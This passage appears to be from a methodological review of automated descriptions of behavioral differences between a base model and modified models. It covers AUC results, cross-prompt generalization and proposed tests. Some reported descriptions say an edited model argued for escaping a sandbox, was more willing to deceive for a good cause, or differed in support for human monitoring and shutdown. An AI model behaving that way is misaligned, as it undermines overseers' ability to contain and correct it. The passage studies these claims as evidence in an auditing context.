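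### From one set of prompts to another

A description may predict outputs well only for prompts like those used to write it. The following table compares the average scores that Pope and colleagues report for validated descriptions in their own contexts and in other contexts. The last column gives the share of the advantage over guessing that remained in other contexts. For example, guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a drop from 0.740 to 0.686 leaves 0.186 of the original 0.240 advantage, or 78%.

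| Change to the model | Prompt bank | AUC in own context | AUC in other contexts | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted traits | Persona | 0.94 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 0.740 | 0.686 | 78% |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 0.703 | 0.636 | 67% |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 0.707 | 0.661 | 78% |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 0.626 | 0.571 | 56% |
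| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 0.709 | 0.608 | 52% |
| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 0.705 | 0.681 | 88% |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 0.588 | 0.551 | 58% |

Pope and colleagues describe the scores in other contexts as only moderately lower. That fits the results for reasoning distillation, which changed how the model answers almost everything, but the descriptions of the edited model lost nearly half of their advantage in two of the three prompt banks.

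Part of this loss may be an artifact of selection. A description counts as validated because it scored well in its own context, so that score tends to include some good luck. Its scores in other contexts don't have this bias, because they played no part in the selection. For knowledge editing on the Persona prompts, where only about 41 of 135 descriptions passed, luck could account for a few hundredths of the difference.

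However, these figures probably overstate how well the descriptions would do on completely new prompts, because the "other contexts" come from the same prompt bank and have the same format. For example, a description of the edited model's rating scales and diagnostic labels might work for all 135 Persona subjects but fail in ordinary conversation. Kempf and colleagues also took their held-out prompts from the same collection as the originals, although that collection consists of real conversations.

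A description can be true even if it scores low in other contexts. GPT-5 wrote that, on prompts about confining an AI system to a sandbox, the edited model treated confinement as imprisonment and argued for escape more often than the original did. The AUC was 0.584 for prompts on that subject and 0.492 elsewhere, as we would expect from a claim about sandboxes. The reader needs to know that the description applies only to that subject.

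The score of 0.584 is a better reason for caution. With 200 judgments, about 2% of useless descriptions would score that high, so we'd expect two or three among 135 useless descriptions. The correction for multiple tests doesn't remove every false positive, and most of those that remain will be near the pass mark. This description is near the pass mark, as is a description of the edited model as more willing to deceive people for a good cause, which scored 0.583. Two descriptions of the model's clinical tone scored higher, at 0.729 and 0.668, so the most worrying claims have the weakest evidence in this hand-picked set of examples.

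### Descriptions that stay the same and predict nothing

Stability is also not enough on its own. A describer that always writes "gives helpful and well-organized answers" is perfectly stable, but if both models are equally helpful and organized, the judge can't use the description to tell them apart, and the AUC will be about 0.5.

Even when a list of differences predicts well, it can be stable without that stability being evidence about the models. GPT-4o listed the usual differences without reading any outputs, and they happened to predict fairly well for Llama 3. Anyone who reused that list would get the same description for every pair of models.

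The Persona descriptions of the unlearned model are a good place to check for this problem, because they did no better than chance and there are three runs to compare. If the same claims came up in every run, they probably reflect what GPT-5 tends to write about any two models, and if they changed from run to run, they probably reflect random features of the samples. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

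### What further tests could add

Planting a known behavior is the most direct way to find out what a describer misses. Findeis and colleagues did this for preferences with a small dataset built from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles the model wrote often closely matched these rules. Like the test with planted personas, this test was fairly easy, because the rules applied to every pair of answers. The retrained Qwen and Gemma models are harder and probably more realistic cases, and the describers found the planted behavior in only one of them.

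Comparing a model with itself would also be useful. Any difference the describer reported would be false, so the number of validated descriptions would directly measure how often the procedure is wrong. The unlearned model can't serve this purpose because the retraining changed it.

Scoring claims one at a time would keep false claims from passing alongside true ones. In the example of short answers and made-up facts, the second claim would fail with its AUC of 0.45. At the prices that Pope and colleagues report, testing a description costs one to three cents, so testing six claims separately would cost between 6 and 20 cents. Testing 810 claims instead of 135 descriptions would mean correcting for more tests, which would raise the smallest AUC that could pass under the strictest correction from 0.68 to 0.70 for 120 judgments. Alternatively, deleting one claim at a time and scoring the remaining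 description on the same outputs would show what each claim adds.

Clifford and colleagues similarly tested each principle separately on up to 100 pairs of answers and dropped those that seldom applied or were often wrong. If a principle was right only slightly more often than chance, the model that wrote it revised it after seeing examples where the principle had succeeded and failed. The revised principles often contain exceptions. For example, one is to prefer specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

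The improved list matched 65.5% of held-out choices when a language model applied it, compared with 64.5% for the original list, a difference well within the margin of error. But agreement between the language model and a majority vote of the principles rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. The principles seem to have become less dependent on how they were applied, which held-out accuracy barely reflected. Individual principles in the original list were also somewhat ambiguous. When two different models both treated one as applicable, they agreed on which answer it favored 72.2% of the time, while the same model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

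The rule for dropping principles would need care in a safety audit because it can remove a claim about harmful advice. For most models, the cutoff was 2% of pairs, which would keep such a claim if it applied to 3.4% of pairs. For DeepSeek, the cutoff was 4%, which would usually remove it.

Testing descriptions on a new prompt bank would take almost as little extra work. Pope and colleagues had already generated at least 16,000 texts for each combination of model change and prompt bank, so they could have the judge apply the Persona descriptions to the BOLD outputs without generating new texts. The results would show which claims are about the model in general and which are about its reaction to personality statements. Testing claims about a narrow subject would require new prompts on the same subject in a different format, such as a user asking for advice about monitoring an AI system at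 work.

A stricter test is to look for prompts that would make the claim fail. The best-known example concerns neurons, so it is only indirect evidence about descriptions of behavior. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) examined GPT-4's explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to. It tested whether each neuron responded to all the texts that fit its explanation and to no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and found little or no sign that they played the role described.

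Prompts for testing a behavioral description should separate its claim from the most likely rival explanations. Suppose the claim is that a model leaves out warnings, and the rival explanation is that it just writes less. The experimenter could ask both models for exactly three sentences about a risky investment. If the target still gives fewer warnings than the other model, length can't be the whole explanation. The experimenter should write down the expected result before generating any answers, because it's easy to reinterpret a vague claim afterward.

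The evidence about human monitoring conflicts, so this kind of test is needed. An experimenter could ask the original and retrained models whether a company should be able to read an AI system's logs or shut it down, and require a one-sentence answer with no reasoning or anecdotes. A judge would rate only how strongly each answer supports monitoring. If the retrained model supported it more, that would be separate evidence for GPT-5's claim. If not, the AUC of 0.730 probably came from the differences in focus and style.
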